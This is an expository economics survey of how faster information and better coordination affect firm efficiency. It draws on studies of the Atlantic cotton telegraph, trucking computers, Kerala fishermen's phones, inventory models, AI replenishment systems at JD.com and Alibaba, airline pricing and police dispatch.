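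Two of the same researchers later found that hurrying is often cheaper than this trade-off suggests. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time compression (dis)economies*, estimated the cost of speeding up 459 oil and gas projects. Finishing a month sooner would have saved an average of $6.3 million per project, and only 12% of the projects would have cost more. Most of these companies apparently had delays they could have removed at no extra cost. Firms with more experienced management wasted less time, so the savings may depend on fixing whatever caused the delays, such as poor planning or late permits, and simply ordering the builders to finish a month earlier might save nothing.

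## What changed when news reached firms sooner?

A new telegraph cable or telephone network speeds up the news for well-run and badly run firms alike, so it offers better evidence than surveys of managers. Economists have studied one telegraph case and one telephone case in detail, along with a third case in which trucking companies chose whether to buy the technology. In all three, faster news seems to have improved efficiency by getting goods or trucks to places where people valued them more. It is less clear how much of that gain the first users kept.

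### Cotton and the Atlantic telegraph

In the 1860s, merchants bought cotton in New York and shipped it to Liverpool to sell to British mills. News of Liverpool's prices crossed the Atlantic by steamship, which usually took about ten days. From July 28, 1866, the news came by telegraph cable instead. Four earlier attempts had failed over almost ten years, so merchants could hardly have planned for the date.

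*Real Effects of Information Frictions* (Steinwender, 2018) uses newspapers from both cities to reconstruct daily prices, shipments and news arrivals for the year before and the year after. In one example of the old delay, Liverpool's price jumped by 12% within two days around September 30, 1865. A ship that reached New York on October 2 carried prices from September 23. New York's price rose, and merchants shipped an unusually large amount, only after news of the jump arrived on October 9.

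| Daily average | Year before the cable | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the news from Liverpool, in working days | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| Liverpool price minus New York price, in pence per pound | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| Cotton shipped from New York to Liverpool, in bales | 460 | 632 |

The price gap fell by 35% and its variance fell by 93%. Exports rose by 37%, and their variance rose by 114%. Exports should vary more when merchants are better informed, because they ship more cotton when demand from the mills is high and less when it is low. Better news also raises average exports, because merchants miss fewer booms, while in slumps they can't cut shipments below zero.

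Steinwender also checked that the news itself was responsible. Before the cable, New York's price followed the Liverpool prices that had arrived by ship and didn't respond to newer ones still at sea.

To turn prices into a gain for the economy, she treated the price gap as a sign of misplaced cotton. Let g be the gap between New York's price on the day a cargo left and Liverpool's price on the day it arrived, after subtracting transport costs. Let b be the amount by which shipping another thousand bales would have narrowed that gap, by raising the price in New York and lowering it in Liverpool. Merchants with perfect foresight would have shipped g / b thousand bales more. The first of those bales would have been worth g more in Liverpool than in New York and the last would have been worth nothing extra, so the average is g / 2. Multiplying the two gives

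loss = g² / (2b)

(If g is negative, merchants shipped too much, and the formula still holds.)

Estimating b is normally difficult because prices and quantities affect each other. But cargoes left for Liverpool before anyone knew what demand would be when they arrived, so Steinwender could measure how the size of the arrivals affected the price, after adjusting for what the merchants had known when they shipped. For New York, she used news from Liverpool as a source of changes in demand. She estimated b at about 1.9 pence per pound of cotton. With bales of about 400 pounds, a gap of one penny for one day cost roughly £440, and a gap of two pence cost four times as much. Because the cost rises faster than the gap, about three quarters of the gain came from making the gap steadier and a quarter from lowering its average.

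The annual loss fell from about £838,000 to £109,000. The difference is about 8% of the value of the cotton exports, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 13%. That interval covers only the uncertainty in b.

The estimate may be too high for another reason. Cotton still took about ten days to cross the ocean, so the cable only reduced the age of a merchant's information at the time of sale from about 20 days to 11. The formula for stale information implies that this can cut the error by at most 45%, yet the estimated loss fell by 87%. Steinwender's simulations explain only about half of the fall in the variance of the gap. Part of the improvement may have come from a calmer second year, since the first began only three months after the American Civil War ended. But she left out some later benefits, such as the smaller stocks that Liverpool eventually needed.

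### Trucks and their dispatchers

A truck that returns empty from a delivery 500 miles away earns nothing on the way home. Its dispatcher can look for a return load, but has to know when and where the truck will be free. Before the 1990s, drivers more than about 25 miles away were out of radio range. They stopped every three or four hours to telephone the office, and the dispatcher could not reach them between calls.

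Two kinds of on-board computer began to spread through American trucking in the late 1980s. Trip recorders stored data on speed, stops and the engine, which the office could read once the truck came back. More advanced systems also reported the truck's position, often by satellite, and carried messages almost immediately. With these systems, a dispatcher could see that a truck would be free in St. Louis by mid-afternoon, offer the space to a shipper nearby and send the driver the new address.

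Hubbard (2003), in *Information, Decisions, and Productivity*, used government surveys of truck owners from 1992 and 1997 to estimate the benefit of advanced on-board computers. The raw figures greatly exaggerate this benefit. In 1997, trucks with these systems drove more than twice as many loaded miles as trucks without a computer, largely because companies had installed the systems in newer trucks that made longer trips.

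Hubbard therefore compared trucks of similar age doing similar work. He also had to separate trucks that ran fuller from trucks that went out more often, but the surveys recorded only the weeks each truck worked, not the shifts. He assumed that old trucks go out less often than new ones but can do as much in each shift. Suppose new trucks work 10% more weeks than old ones and drive 20% more loaded miles. Under his assumption, 10% more weeks then corresponds to about 20% more shifts. If trucks with computers also work 10% more weeks but drive 25% more loaded miles, the extra shifts account for 20 percentage points, and the remaining 5 come from making better use of each shift.

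By this method, the advanced systems raised loaded miles per shift by about 13% in 1997. For a driver working 40 hours a week, that is about five fewer hours spent idle or driving an empty truck. Trip recorders had no clear effect, so the gain probably came from better dispatching rather than closer supervision of drivers. The result hardly changed when Hubbard adjusted for the truck's home state and cargo.

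Hubbard couldn't identify the companies, however, and the ones that bought the systems may already have been good at finding loads. If that explained the results, early buyers should have stood out in the 1992 data too, but those data show no clear benefit. He suggests that dispatchers needed time and better software to learn to use the information.

About a quarter of trucks had the advanced systems by 1997, so a 13% gain for each of those trucks amounts to 3.3% for the whole industry, or roughly $16 billion a year. This assumes that the extra loads didn't come from other trucking companies. If a dispatcher won a return load that a rival's truck would otherwise have carried, the comparison would include the gain but not the rival's loss.

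The gains were also uneven. Long-haul trucks that had the systems and pulled enclosed, general-purpose trailers made up about 15% of the fleet but accounted for 73% of the benefit. The estimated benefit was zero for long-haul trucks that pulled other kinds of trailers under contract. Contracts usually cover repeated trips, so dispatchers have less to rearrange.

The computers also affected who owned the trucks. A manufacturer can run its own fleet or hire a carrier, which serves many customers and is usually better at finding return loads. A manufacturer's own drivers often have other duties, such as unloading and sorting the goods, and it is hard to tell from an arrival time whether they divided their day sensibly. In *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, Baker and Hubbard (2002) used surveys from 1987, 1992 and 1997 to follow groups of trucks with the same home state, cargo, trailer and distance.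 In groups where the share of trucks with trip recorders rose by 20 percentage points more than in other groups, the share in companies' own fleets rose by about 2 points more. Upgrading 20% of trucks from trip recorders to the advanced systems shifted about 3 percentage points of trucks from companies' own fleets to carriers for hire.

Better monitoring moved work in-house, while better dispatch information moved it to outside specialists. Comparing changes within each group rules out permanent differences between kinds of haul as the explanation, but a group's shipping needs could still have changed at the same time as its use of computers. If the result is right, faster information doesn't necessarily favor the company that does everything itself. A carrier with many customers can combine more market information about loads than a manufacturer can.

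### Sardines and mobile phones

On the morning of January 14, 1997, eleven fishermen dumped their sardines in the sea because no buyers were left at Badagara, a beach market in the Indian state of Kerala. At two other markets within 15 kilometers, 27 buyers were about to leave without any fish. Fishermen could not learn prices while at sea and could usually visit only one market a day, so they sold at the nearest one.

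Jensen (2007), in *The Digital Provide*, surveyed 300 fishing crews every week from 1996 to 2001, while mobile phone service spread along the coast. The signal reached far enough out to sea for crews to call buyers in several markets before choosing where to land. Three regions got service at different times, so those that had it could be compared with regions that didn't have it yet. The table gives averages for the periods just before and just after each region got service.

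| | Region 1 (January 1997) | Region 2 (July 1998) | Region 3 (May 2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews selling outside their local area | 0% → 34% | 0% → 36% | 0% → 30% |
| Highest minus lowest price across markets, in rupees per kilogram | 7.6 → 1.9 | 7.3 → 1.8 | 7.6 → 2.6 |
| Crews unable to sell their catch | 8% → 0% | 4% → 0% | 6% → 0% |

Prices changed within weeks of the phones' arrival in each region and barely changed in the regions without them. Any other cause would need to have reached the same three regions on the same three dates. The amount of fish that crews caught also stayed the same.

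Fishermen's profits rose by 8% on average, while the price consumers paid fell by 4%. Both sides could gain because people were now eating fish that crews used to throw away. Jensen estimates that consumer surplus, the difference between what the sardines were worth to people and what they paid, rose by 6%. That gain was tiny compared with a household's total spending.

Later fieldwork suggests that phones alone might not do the same elsewhere. Srinivasan and Burrell (2015), in *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists*, returned to the region in 2012 and conducted 80 interviews with people throughout the fish trade. They found no reason to reject Jensen's result on efficiency, but they argue that it depended on fishermen being free to choose their market. Cooperatives and government-backed societies had earlier weakened the hold of powerful buyers by investing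 in boats and equipment and organizing auctions. A fisherman who must sell to his lender gains little from learning of a better price down the coast. Jensen had also noted this condition and reported that fishermen in his area faced no such restrictions. Geography mattered too, since many landing sites in southern Kerala are dangerous during the monsoon.

Only some of the people Srinivasan and Burrell interviewed relied on phones to check prices. Most valued phones more for keeping up business relationships, coordinating work and getting help in an emergency. The interviews took place eleven years after Jensen's survey ended, so they are better evidence of which conditions matter than of how crews first used their phones.

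### Who kept the gains

Cotton merchants probably kept very little of the gain from faster news. The exchanges had newsrooms that gave every merchant the latest prices for free, so subscribing to the telegraph news gave no merchant a lead over rivals. Steinwender found that the trade was highly competitive both before and after the cable. In her model, merchants expect only to cover their costs in both periods, and the gain goes to cotton growers, mills and the mills' customers. She doesn't estimate how those groups divided it, and she infers the merchants' share from competition without measuring their profits.

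Hubbard's trucking data show how the trucks ran but not what their owners earned or charged. The most popular advanced system cost about $100 a month to lease, less than 1% of a truck's operating costs, so rivals could easily get one. Trucking companies also had thin profit margins. Both facts suggest that competition made them pass much of the saving on to their customers. Learning to use the systems took longer than getting them, so the companies that learned first may have earned unusually high profits for a few years.

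In Kerala, the advantage of having a phone before other crews must have shrunk quickly. On that January morning in 1997, the average boat carried 381 kilograms of fish. With a price gap of 7.6 rupees a kilogram, the first crew to know every price could have earned up to 2,900 rupees more, before paying for fuel, by choosing the best market over the worst. Once enough crews did the same, the gap fell to 1.9 rupees and the most a crew could gain fell to about 700. In each region, the share of crews with phones leveled off within months, at between 60% and 75%.

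Yet fishermen as a group stayed better off. Srinivasan and Burrell point to Jensen's finding that smaller boats without phones also earned more, because the boats with phones went elsewhere when the local catch was large. New competitors might eventually have removed these profits, but fishing required expensive equipment and specialized knowledge, and most fishermen came from a few subcastes. Jensen found no sign that phones drew more crews into the trade.

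## What is a faster response worth in making and stocking goods?

The Atlantic cable helped cotton merchants because they had to commit to a cargo before they knew what it would sell for in Liverpool. Shops and factories similarly have to order or make goods before they know how many people will want them, and a faster response lets them wait longer before committing.

### Ordering before demand is known

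Suppose a shop can order winter coats only once. It buys them for £50 each, sells them for £100 and clears any leftovers in spring for £25. It misses out on £50 of profit for each coat it could have sold but didn't stock, and loses £25 on each one left over.

Let F be the probability that the current order is enough to meet demand. One more coat would earn £50 with probability 1 − F and lose £25 with probability F. The shop should keep adding coats until the expected gain and loss are equal, which happens when

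F = (price − cost) / (price − salvage value)

The salvage value is the clearance price. Here F is 50/75, so the shop should order enough coats to meet demand in two winters out of three. (Textbooks call this the newsvendor problem, because a newspaper seller faces it every morning.)

Suppose that the shop's forecast is a bell curve centered on 1,000 coats, with a standard deviation of 400. If it could order a few weeks later, it would know more, and the standard deviation would fall to 200. The expected profit from the best order is

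(price − cost) × mean − (price − salvage value) × standard deviation × φ(z)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the order exceeds the mean, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. In this example z is 0.43 and φ(z) is 0.364.

| Average result | Ordering early | Ordering later |
|---|---|---|
| Best order | 1,172 | 1,086 |
| Customers who find no coat | 88 | 44 |
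| Coats left over | 260 | 130 |
| Expected profit | £39,100 | £44,500 |

Waiting adds about £5,450, or 14%, to the shop's profit before rent and wages. If rent and wages cost £30,000, final profit rises by 60%, from about £9,100 to £14,500. A large percentage increase in profit may therefore reflect how small the profit was more than how much money the firm saved.

About £3,250 of the gain comes from having fewer leftovers. This is an efficiency gain, because the factory could have made something more useful than coats that end up on the clearance rail. The other £2,200 comes from the 44 extra customers who find a coat. If they would otherwise have bought one from another shop, the shop has mostly taken this money from a rival.

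The loss from a bad forecast is proportional here to the standard deviation of the forecast error, while the formula for stale information gives the squared error, so small improvements in speed look less valuable. When the umbrella chain made all its decisions instantly but still waited six days for delivery, its squared error fell from 88% of the variance to 72%. The standard deviation is the square root of that, so it fell by only 10%, and the cost of wrong orders would fall by about as much. If the umbrellas also arrived the next day, that cost would fall by 53%.

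### Waiting for the first orders

A firm can make part of its output in advance and decide on the rest after the first sales. It makes sense to start with the products whose demand is easiest to forecast and to save some capacity for the others.

Fisher and Raman (1996), in *Reducing the Cost of Demand Uncertainty Through Accurate Response to Early Sales*, worked out how a maker of fashion skiwear could use early sales to plan its later production. Skiwear has a short selling season and takes a long time to produce, so a manufacturer normally commits most of its production before it has any information about demand. This firm already adjusted its later production informally. Fisher and Raman estimated that their method would raise profits by 60% over the informal approach and roughly quadruple them compared with not responding at all.

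Together, these figures imply that the informal approach had already raised profits to about two and a half times the level with no response. The better method then added about as much again, using early sales that the firm could already see. So roughly half of the total gain came from being able to respond, and the other half from working out the response properly. (These are estimates for one firm in a business where forecasting is unusually hard, so a maker of plain socks should expect much less.)

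### Why orders swing more than sales

The skiwear maker could learn from early orders, but orders can mislead a supplier. In *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997), Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang analyze the bullwhip effect, in which a firm's orders vary more than its sales and the swings grow with each step up the supply chain. Procter & Gamble, for example, found that distributors' orders for diapers varied more than consumer demand could explain.

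Suppose a shop usually sells 20 umbrellas a day, but sells 30 today. If the day-to-day correlation in sales is 0.9, it should expect to sell 29 tomorrow, about 28 the day after, and so on. So it orders 30 umbrellas to replace the ones it sold, plus some more to cover the higher sales it now expects. It needs 9 more if deliveries are immediate, but 62 more if they take ten days, because the order has to cover a much longer period of high demand. With the ten-day wait, the supplier receives an order for 92 umbrellas after a day on which customers bought 30. When sales drift back to normal, the shop has too much stock on the way and cuts its orders sharply.

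With r as the day-to-day correlation again and L as the delivery time in days, a result from Lee and colleagues' model gives

variance of orders / variance of sales = 1 + 2r(1 − r^(L+1))(1 − r^(L+2)) / (1 − r)

With r at 0.9, this ratio is 1.3 for immediate delivery, 6.3 for six days and 9.9 for ten. The model assumes that the shop can return unwanted stock for free, which matters more when deliveries are slow, so the larger figures are rough. But the ratio clearly rises with delivery time. A wholesaler that treats the 92 umbrellas as a sign of changing demand will pass an even larger swing on to the factory.

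Better decision-makers wouldn't necessarily prevent this. In the Beer Distribution Game, an exercise in which four players manage stock along a supply chain, John Sterman found similar swings and blamed them on the players' mistakes, particularly their tendency to forget stock they had already ordered. Lee and colleagues agree that such mistakes happen, but every firm in their model makes the best decision it can with the information it has, and orders still swing. Software that keeps track of every order would therefore remove only part of the problem.

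Orders also swing because firms place them in batches. Suppose that 20 shops each sell an average of 100 items a day, with a standard deviation of 20, and each shop orders once every five days. Their combined daily sales have a standard deviation of about 89. If the shops pick their ordering days at random, the standard deviation of their combined daily orders is about 900. If they all order on the same day, it is about 4,000. If four shops order each day, it is about 89, the same as for sales. A company that owns all the shops could schedule orders this way, and cheaper ordering would let each shop order every day.

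The other two causes are discounts and shortages. Retailers stock up when a manufacturer cuts its price and then order little until they have sold the goods. When they expect a shortage, they order more than they need, because manufacturers often divide scarce goods in proportion to orders. General Motors avoids rewarding inflated orders by allocating scarce cars according to each dealer's past sales.

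### Better data or faster deliveries?

When orders mislead suppliers, showing them the retailers' sales and stock figures seems a natural remedy. *Supply Chain Inventory Management and the Value of Shared Information* (Cachon and Fisher, 2000) compares the value of this information with that of moving goods faster. Its model has one supplier and a group of identical retailers, and includes the costs of holding stock and making customers wait.

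Sharing the data reduced these costs by 2.2% on average and by 12.1% at most. Cachon and Fisher also calculated that no policy could have saved more than 3.4% on average. By contrast, cutting the time between order and delivery nearly in half saved 21%, and halving the size of each batch saved 22%.

This is good evidence that physical speed matters more than information, but only in a stable market. Customer demand in the model varies randomly around a fixed level, so a supplier never needs to detect a shift. In the umbrella example, where one busy day predicts another, sales figures would help the supplier tell a real change in demand from the shop's own restocking. Cui and colleagues found larger benefits from sharing data in practice, where a retailer's data improved the forecasts for every product they studied. They also cite a report from GlobalNetXchange, a consortium of more than 30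 trading partners, that joint planning reduced inventory costs by 5% to 20%. Those partners both shared data and planned their restocking together, so the savings don't measure the value of the data alone.

Some of the delay comes before a firm places its order. For the umbrella chain, this was four days out of ten, so instant decisions would cut the total by 40% even if delivery were no faster. Cachon and Fisher treat shorter lead times as a benefit of faster order processing, and smaller batches as a benefit of cheaper processing. An AI-run firm could plausibly gain both, within the limits of production and transport.

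A press release from INFORMS (2000), the society that publishes the journal, says the model best fits food manufacturers and supermarkets. It reports that the pasta maker Barilla cut its lead time from over a week to two days, and that the Texas grocery chain H.E.B. shortened its lead time by six to ten days. The 21% saving applies only to the costs in the model. A supermarket spends far more on buying food than on holding it, so its total costs would fall by a much smaller percentage.

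### Sending clothes to the right shops

Combining information can also help a firm decide where to send goods it already has. The clothing retailer Zara must divide a limited stock of each article among its shops, and a shop takes an article off display when one of its key sizes runs out. A few medium shirts may therefore be worth more in a shop that has every other size than in one that has almost none.

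Zara used to rely heavily on requests from store managers to decide shipments, and managers often asked for more than they needed when they suspected a shortage, much like the retailers in Lee and colleagues' model. Caro and Gallien (2010), in *Inventory Management of a Fast-Fashion Retail Network*, replaced this procedure with a program that predicts each store's sales from its demand forecast and its stock of each size. The program then chooses shipments to all the stores together to maximize total predicted sales.

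In a controlled pilot at Zara, the new method raised sales by 3% to 4%, equivalent to about $275 million in extra revenue for 2007. The pilot compared two ways of choosing weekly shipments, so the gain came from better use of information, not faster deliveries. Some of the extra customers may have come from other clothes shops, but Zara also made better use of shirts it had already produced.

### Replenishment by learning algorithms

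Large online retailers now use AI to decide how much to order. In *ORPR*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested such a system at the Chinese retailer JD.com in September 2025. They first trained a neural network to imitate the decisions of a conventional optimization model, then improved it with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its choices. The network has only a few million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model.

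The system ordered 331 snack products for 30 days, covering 3,899 combinations of product and warehouse. JD.com's managers chose the products and favored those for which staff rarely changed the automated orders. Zhao and colleagues compared the chosen products with similar ones that stayed on the company's existing algorithm. Products on the new system had 5.27 fewer days of stock and 29.95% lower holding costs, and were in stock slightly more often.

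That comparison almost certainly overstates the benefit. Zhao and colleagues also measured changes since the previous September, when both groups had used the old algorithm. Holding costs rose by 3.7% for the chosen products and 22.05% for the others. The chosen products' costs were therefore about 15% lower than if they had grown as fast as the others'. Together, the two results also imply that the chosen products' holding costs were already about 18% lower than the others' in 2024, before they switched to the new system. By the second method, the reduction in stock was 4.07 days.

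Even that estimate could be biased, because products can compete for the same warehouse space. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) analyzes tests that assign each product one of two demand forecasters. If one forecaster tends to predict higher demand, such a test usually exaggerates the benefit of switching every product to the better one. If the forecasters differ mainly in how widely their errors vary, the bias disappears as the number of products grows.

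*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2025 a learned policy handled replenishment for every product that Alibaba sold on its Tmall site, or more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. For each combination, a neural network chooses a target level of stock, and the system orders the difference between the target and what it already has or expects to receive. This stops a network with little training from making obvious mistakes, such as placing a huge order for something that already fills the warehouse.

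Xie and colleagues compared the results for April 2025 with a simulation of the old algorithm. The new policy kept one to two fewer days of stock, and products ran out about as often. They estimate that it cut stock by 350 million RMB, or 7% of a total of about 5 billion, saving about 13.3 million RMB a year in capital costs. The estimate depends on the simulation, which relies on a guess about what customers would have bought when a product was out of stock.

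Holding less stock without running out more often is an efficiency gain, but these two systems replaced other algorithms, so we can't tell from the results how much either would improve on human buyers. The results also provide little evidence about decision speed. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Alibaba retrains its policy only about every six weeks, using the latest 90 days of data.

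## What do firms gain from pooling their information, and what does coordination cost them?

Zara sold 3% to 4% more clothes when it planned the shipments to all its shops together, but that was one decision at one company. Studies of whole firms and factories find average gains of about the same size from wider use of data, though many workplaces seem to gain nothing. Employees also spend a good part of the week passing information to each other.

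### Companies that rely on data

*Strength in Numbers* (Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Kim, 2011) compared 179 large American companies using a 2008 survey. Human resources managers rated how much their company relied on data to create new products, how much it relied on data for decisions in general, and whether it had the data it needed. The researchers combined these answers into an index and matched it to the companies' accounts for 2005 to 2009.

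Companies one standard deviation above the mean on this index had 4.6% higher sales than others in the same industry with the same materials, capital and staff. The comparison also holds the number of IT employees constant, so a larger IT department doesn't explain the difference.

Spare money or good management could explain both the heavy use of data and the higher sales. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore used characteristics that should affect a company's productivity only through how much it uses data: its age, how easily it could reorganize, and how consistent its practices were across units. The estimate rose to 5.9%, but it became much less precise and was significant only at the 10% level.

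It's also doubtful that these characteristics affect productivity only through data. A company that reorganizes easily and runs all its units the same way probably has good managers, who could raise productivity without data. The researchers checked that the three characteristics gave similar answers, but the answers would also be similar if all three characteristics reflected good management.

The evidence on profits is weaker. Companies that scored higher on the index earned a higher return on equity, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the use of data was the reason.

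### Forecasting in American factories

*The Power of Prediction* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran, 2021) uses a much larger sample. The researchers worked with the US Census Bureau to add a question to a mandatory 2015 survey of manufacturers, asking how often each plant relied on predictive analytics, meaning statistical models that forecast things like demand or production. The answers cover about 30,000 plants and more than half of the manufacturing economy. Among plants with data for both years, 73% used predictive analytics in 2010 and 80% did in 2015. Most used it only yearly or monthly, so the results are about better information more than faster decisions.

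Plants that used predictive analytics had 2.9% higher sales, or $918,000 a year at the average plant, than plants that had the same conventional inputs but didn't use it. Adjusting for IT equipment, workers' education, the production process and management practices as well reduced the difference to 1.45%, or $464,000. About half of the apparent benefit therefore came from other advantages that these plants tended to have.

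The timing of the gains suggests that forecasting was at least partly responsible for the rest. Plants that adopted it between 2010 and 2015 did no better than plants without it until 2013, but they pulled ahead in 2014 and by 2016 had caught up with plants that adopted it before 2010. So the adopters probably weren't just better plants all along, although a new manager could have introduced forecasting and improved other things at the same time. Brynjolfsson and McElheran (2017) found a similar pattern for data-driven decision making in general. Productivity rose by at least 3%, but only after a plant adopted the practice, and the gap between early and late adopters narrowed over time.

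Government regulation offered another test. About a quarter of the plants said that regulators had a say in what data they collected, for example because they had to monitor their emissions. Once a plant has the sensors and trained staff to do this, forecasting becomes easier, even if nobody expected it to be profitable. Using these differences in regulation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that each step up in the frequency of forecasting, such as from yearly to monthly, raised sales by about 5%, rather than the 0.9% found in the simple comparison.

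Taken literally, the larger figure means a plant that went from no forecasting to daily forecasting could raise its sales by more than 20%, which is hard to believe. The researchers suggest that errors in the survey answers made the simple estimate too low, or that the plants that regulators pushed into collecting data had the most to gain. But compulsory data could also help a plant that never forecasts anything. The researchers mention the aluminum producer Alcoa, where a new chief executive's campaign for worker safety produced data on equipment performance and maintenance. Managers analyzed the new measures more often and tied pay to them, and productivity improved, probably at least partly because the company was measuring things properly.

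Both of these studies measure output by sales in dollars, so higher prices would also look like higher productivity.

### What else a plant needs

Forecasting brought an average gain of 1% to 3%, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that plants gained little or nothing unless they had at least one of three complements, meaning things that make forecasting more valuable. These were a large stock of IT equipment, a high share of workers with a bachelor's degree, and a production process designed for a steady flow.

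IT equipment collects and stores the data, and educated workers can work out what a forecast implies for the plant. The production process matters because models are trained on past data. In a plant that makes one product continuously, sensors record the same few quantities all day, and conditions will probably be similar tomorrow. A workshop that makes small batches to order has less comparable data, and its next job may be unlike any it has done.

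The average plant had about $175,000 worth of IT equipment, and about 15% of its workers had a degree. A company can buy more equipment and hire different people, though it may take years to get them working well together, as it did for truck dispatchers. The production process is harder to change. About 35% of the plants had a high-flow design, and fewer than 0.7% a year switched to continuous flow. An AI-run firm might be able to do the educated workers' jobs itself, but it would still have the same factory design.

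The 2008 survey of large companies also gives some evidence of complements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that each dollar of IT capital went with about $6.50 more in market value at companies one standard deviation above the mean in their use of data. They found no such difference for buildings and machinery. (The estimate for IT is imprecise, and investors may have been valuing something else that these companies had in common.)

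### More history or more products?

A large retailer might expect to forecast better than a small one because it sees the sales of so many products. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, tested this with sales data from Amazon. Statistical theory suggests that forecast errors should shrink in proportion to

1/√N + 1/√T

where N is the number of products and T is the number of periods for which a product has been on sale. Both terms have diminishing returns. Going from 25 weeks of history to 100 halves the second term, while the next 75 weeks cut it by only about a quarter.

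Amazon's forecasts improved as a product's history grew, with diminishing returns. But adding more products to a category made almost no difference, with a few exceptions. If the theory had also held for products, going from 100 to 10,000 of them would have cut the first term by 90%.

One likely reason is that the products had too little in common. In the models of large firms, sharing information helps when the same cause affects demand everywhere, but sales of one kitchen knife may be little help in predicting next week's sales of another. The result applies only to pooling sales data across products, not to combining different kinds of information about the same product, such as its price, its stock and the number of people viewing it online.

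Bajari and colleagues also found that Amazon's forecasts improved over time for reasons unrelated to the amount of data. They attribute this improvement to new models and technology. This may be a more important advantage of size, because Amazon has to develop a better forecasting method only once and can then use it for every product, even if one product's sales figures don't help predict another's.

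### An airline with three pricing departments

Even a company with plenty of data can combine it badly. In *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2024) studied a large American airline using its internal data and models. The airline's prices made sense only once the researchers took account of how it divided the work. They didn't fit economists' usual assumption that a firm sets prices as if one person made all the decisions. The researchers describe three departments (network planning, pricing and revenue management) that each supply inputs to a rule called Expected Marginal Seat Revenue.

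Rules of this kind decide how many seats to hold back for passengers who book late and pay more. Suppose vacationers book early at $100 and business travelers book late at $300. The airline should hold back another seat as long as the chance of selling it for $300 is more than one third. If the forecast of late demand is a bell curve centered on 30 passengers with a standard deviation of 10, the airline should hold back 34 seats.

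An earlier version of *Organizational Structure and Pricing* reports that the departments used persistently biased forecasts and coordinated poorly. The airline's pricing also ignored the effect of one ticket's price on demand for another. In the example, one in five vacationers who find the cheap tickets gone might pay $300. Turning a vacationer away would then be worth more, and the airline should hold back a seat whenever

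0.2 × $300 + 0.8 × $300 × (chance of selling it late) > $100

This is true if the chance is more than one in six, so the airline should hold back 40 seats instead of 34.

Now suppose the revenue management department's forecast is five passengers too high. The rule then holds back 39 seats, which is almost right because the errors in the forecast and the rule nearly cancel out. If somebody corrects only the forecast, the airline goes back to holding 34 seats and sells six others too cheaply. A manager who tested the better forecast on its own would conclude that it loses money.

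These numbers are invented, and mistakes don't always cancel out so neatly. At the real airline, the researchers estimated that correcting only one team's biases would have little effect on the market. They also found that the teams didn't make the best adjustments for each other's biases. To benefit from better information, the airline would have to change several inputs together, which is difficult when each belongs to a different department.

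A single decision-maker with the right information would by definition set the most profitable prices, so the airline would earn at least as much as it does with separate departments. But Hortaçsu and colleagues estimate that those prices would reduce welfare, which in studies like this normally means the firm's profit plus whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay. If that is the meaning here, passengers would lose more than the airline gained. Better integration would help this airline charge each passenger as much as possible, so the extra profit would come at least partly from market power, whereas at Zara better integration got shirts to people who wanted them.

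### What a conversation is worth

The airline's departments were badly coordinated, but even good coordination takes time. Data from Greater Manchester Police give an unusually clean measure of both the time it takes and the benefit it brings. When someone reports an emergency, a call handler types a description into the computer system. A radio operator reads it and sends an officer.

*Face-to-Face Communication in Organizations* (Battiston, Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier, 2021) studies the effect of being able to talk in person, using records of nearly a million incidents. From November 2009 to January 2012, call handlers and operators worked in four buildings. Each operator covered a fixed area, but each call went to the next free handler in any building, so the handler and operator were in the same room by chance about a quarter of the time. Every pair could exchange electronic messages,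 so comparing pairs in the same room with other pairs shows what conversation adds to written communication.

Officers arrived about 2% sooner when the handler and operator shared a room, but the handler took 2.5% longer to become available for the next call. At the median response time of 20 minutes, 2% is 24 seconds. The handlers' average gap between calls was a little over a minute, so 2.5% is less than two seconds. By these rough estimates, conversations between handlers and operators seem to have saved much more time than they took.

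Battiston and colleagues explain the handler's choice with a model of two queues. In a simplified version, where a minute of the handler's help saves the operator a minute, the handler tries to minimize

1 / (a − x) + w / (b + x)

Here a is the handler's spare capacity, the number of calls an hour they could handle beyond those that arrive, and b is the operator's. The average delay at each stage, in hours, is one divided by the spare capacity. The handler gives up x of their spare capacity to help the operator, and w is how much the handler cares about the operator's delay compared with their own.

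If a is 10 and b is 4, a caller waits an average of 6 minutes for the handler's part and 15 minutes for the operator's. A handler who cares equally about both delays would give the operator 3 units of capacity. Each part would then take about 8.6 minutes, and the total would fall from 21 minutes to about 17. But if w is 0.16 or less, the handler doesn't help at all.

Police supervisors judged handlers partly on how quickly they became available again, and handlers helped operators less in the month of their annual performance review. They helped more just after a pay upgrade, when they had less to gain from looking quick. The coordination cost therefore came partly from how the police assessed handlers, and not only from the time needed to talk.

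In January 2012 the police moved all the handlers into one building and the operators into two others. Pairs who had once shared a room were no longer faster than other pairs. Battiston and colleagues estimate that the move raised response times for violent crimes by 8%, or about a minute at the median. Handlers and operators had probably talked more about urgent incidents, so the average of 2% understates how much conversation helped in those cases.

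### Moving a company's meetings online

HCL Technologies, a large Indian IT company, had its employees start working from home in March 2020. *Work from Home and Productivity* (Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth, 2023) followed more than 10,000 of them from April 2019 to August 2020. Software recorded how long each employee actively worked. The company measured output against monthly targets, such as the number of pieces of code that met the client's standards.

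Recorded work rose from about five hours a day to seven, while output stayed the same or fell slightly. Output per hour fell by 19% when individual ratios are averaged, or by about 28% when average output is divided by average hours. For a group of 914 employees, the fall was only 8% when a different record of working hours was used.

Gibbs and colleagues also had data on how the smaller group spent its time. After adjusting for trends, weekly working hours rose by 2.7, including 0.7 more hours in meetings and calls, while time in uninterrupted blocks of at least two hours fell by 1.4 hours. This implies about three and a half more hours of work a week in short stretches between interruptions. Meetings took up only about a quarter of the extra time, and breaking up the day may have done more damage. Employees who had dealt with many colleagues before the move added 6 hours a week, compared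 with 3.5 for the others, as one would expect if coordination had become harder.

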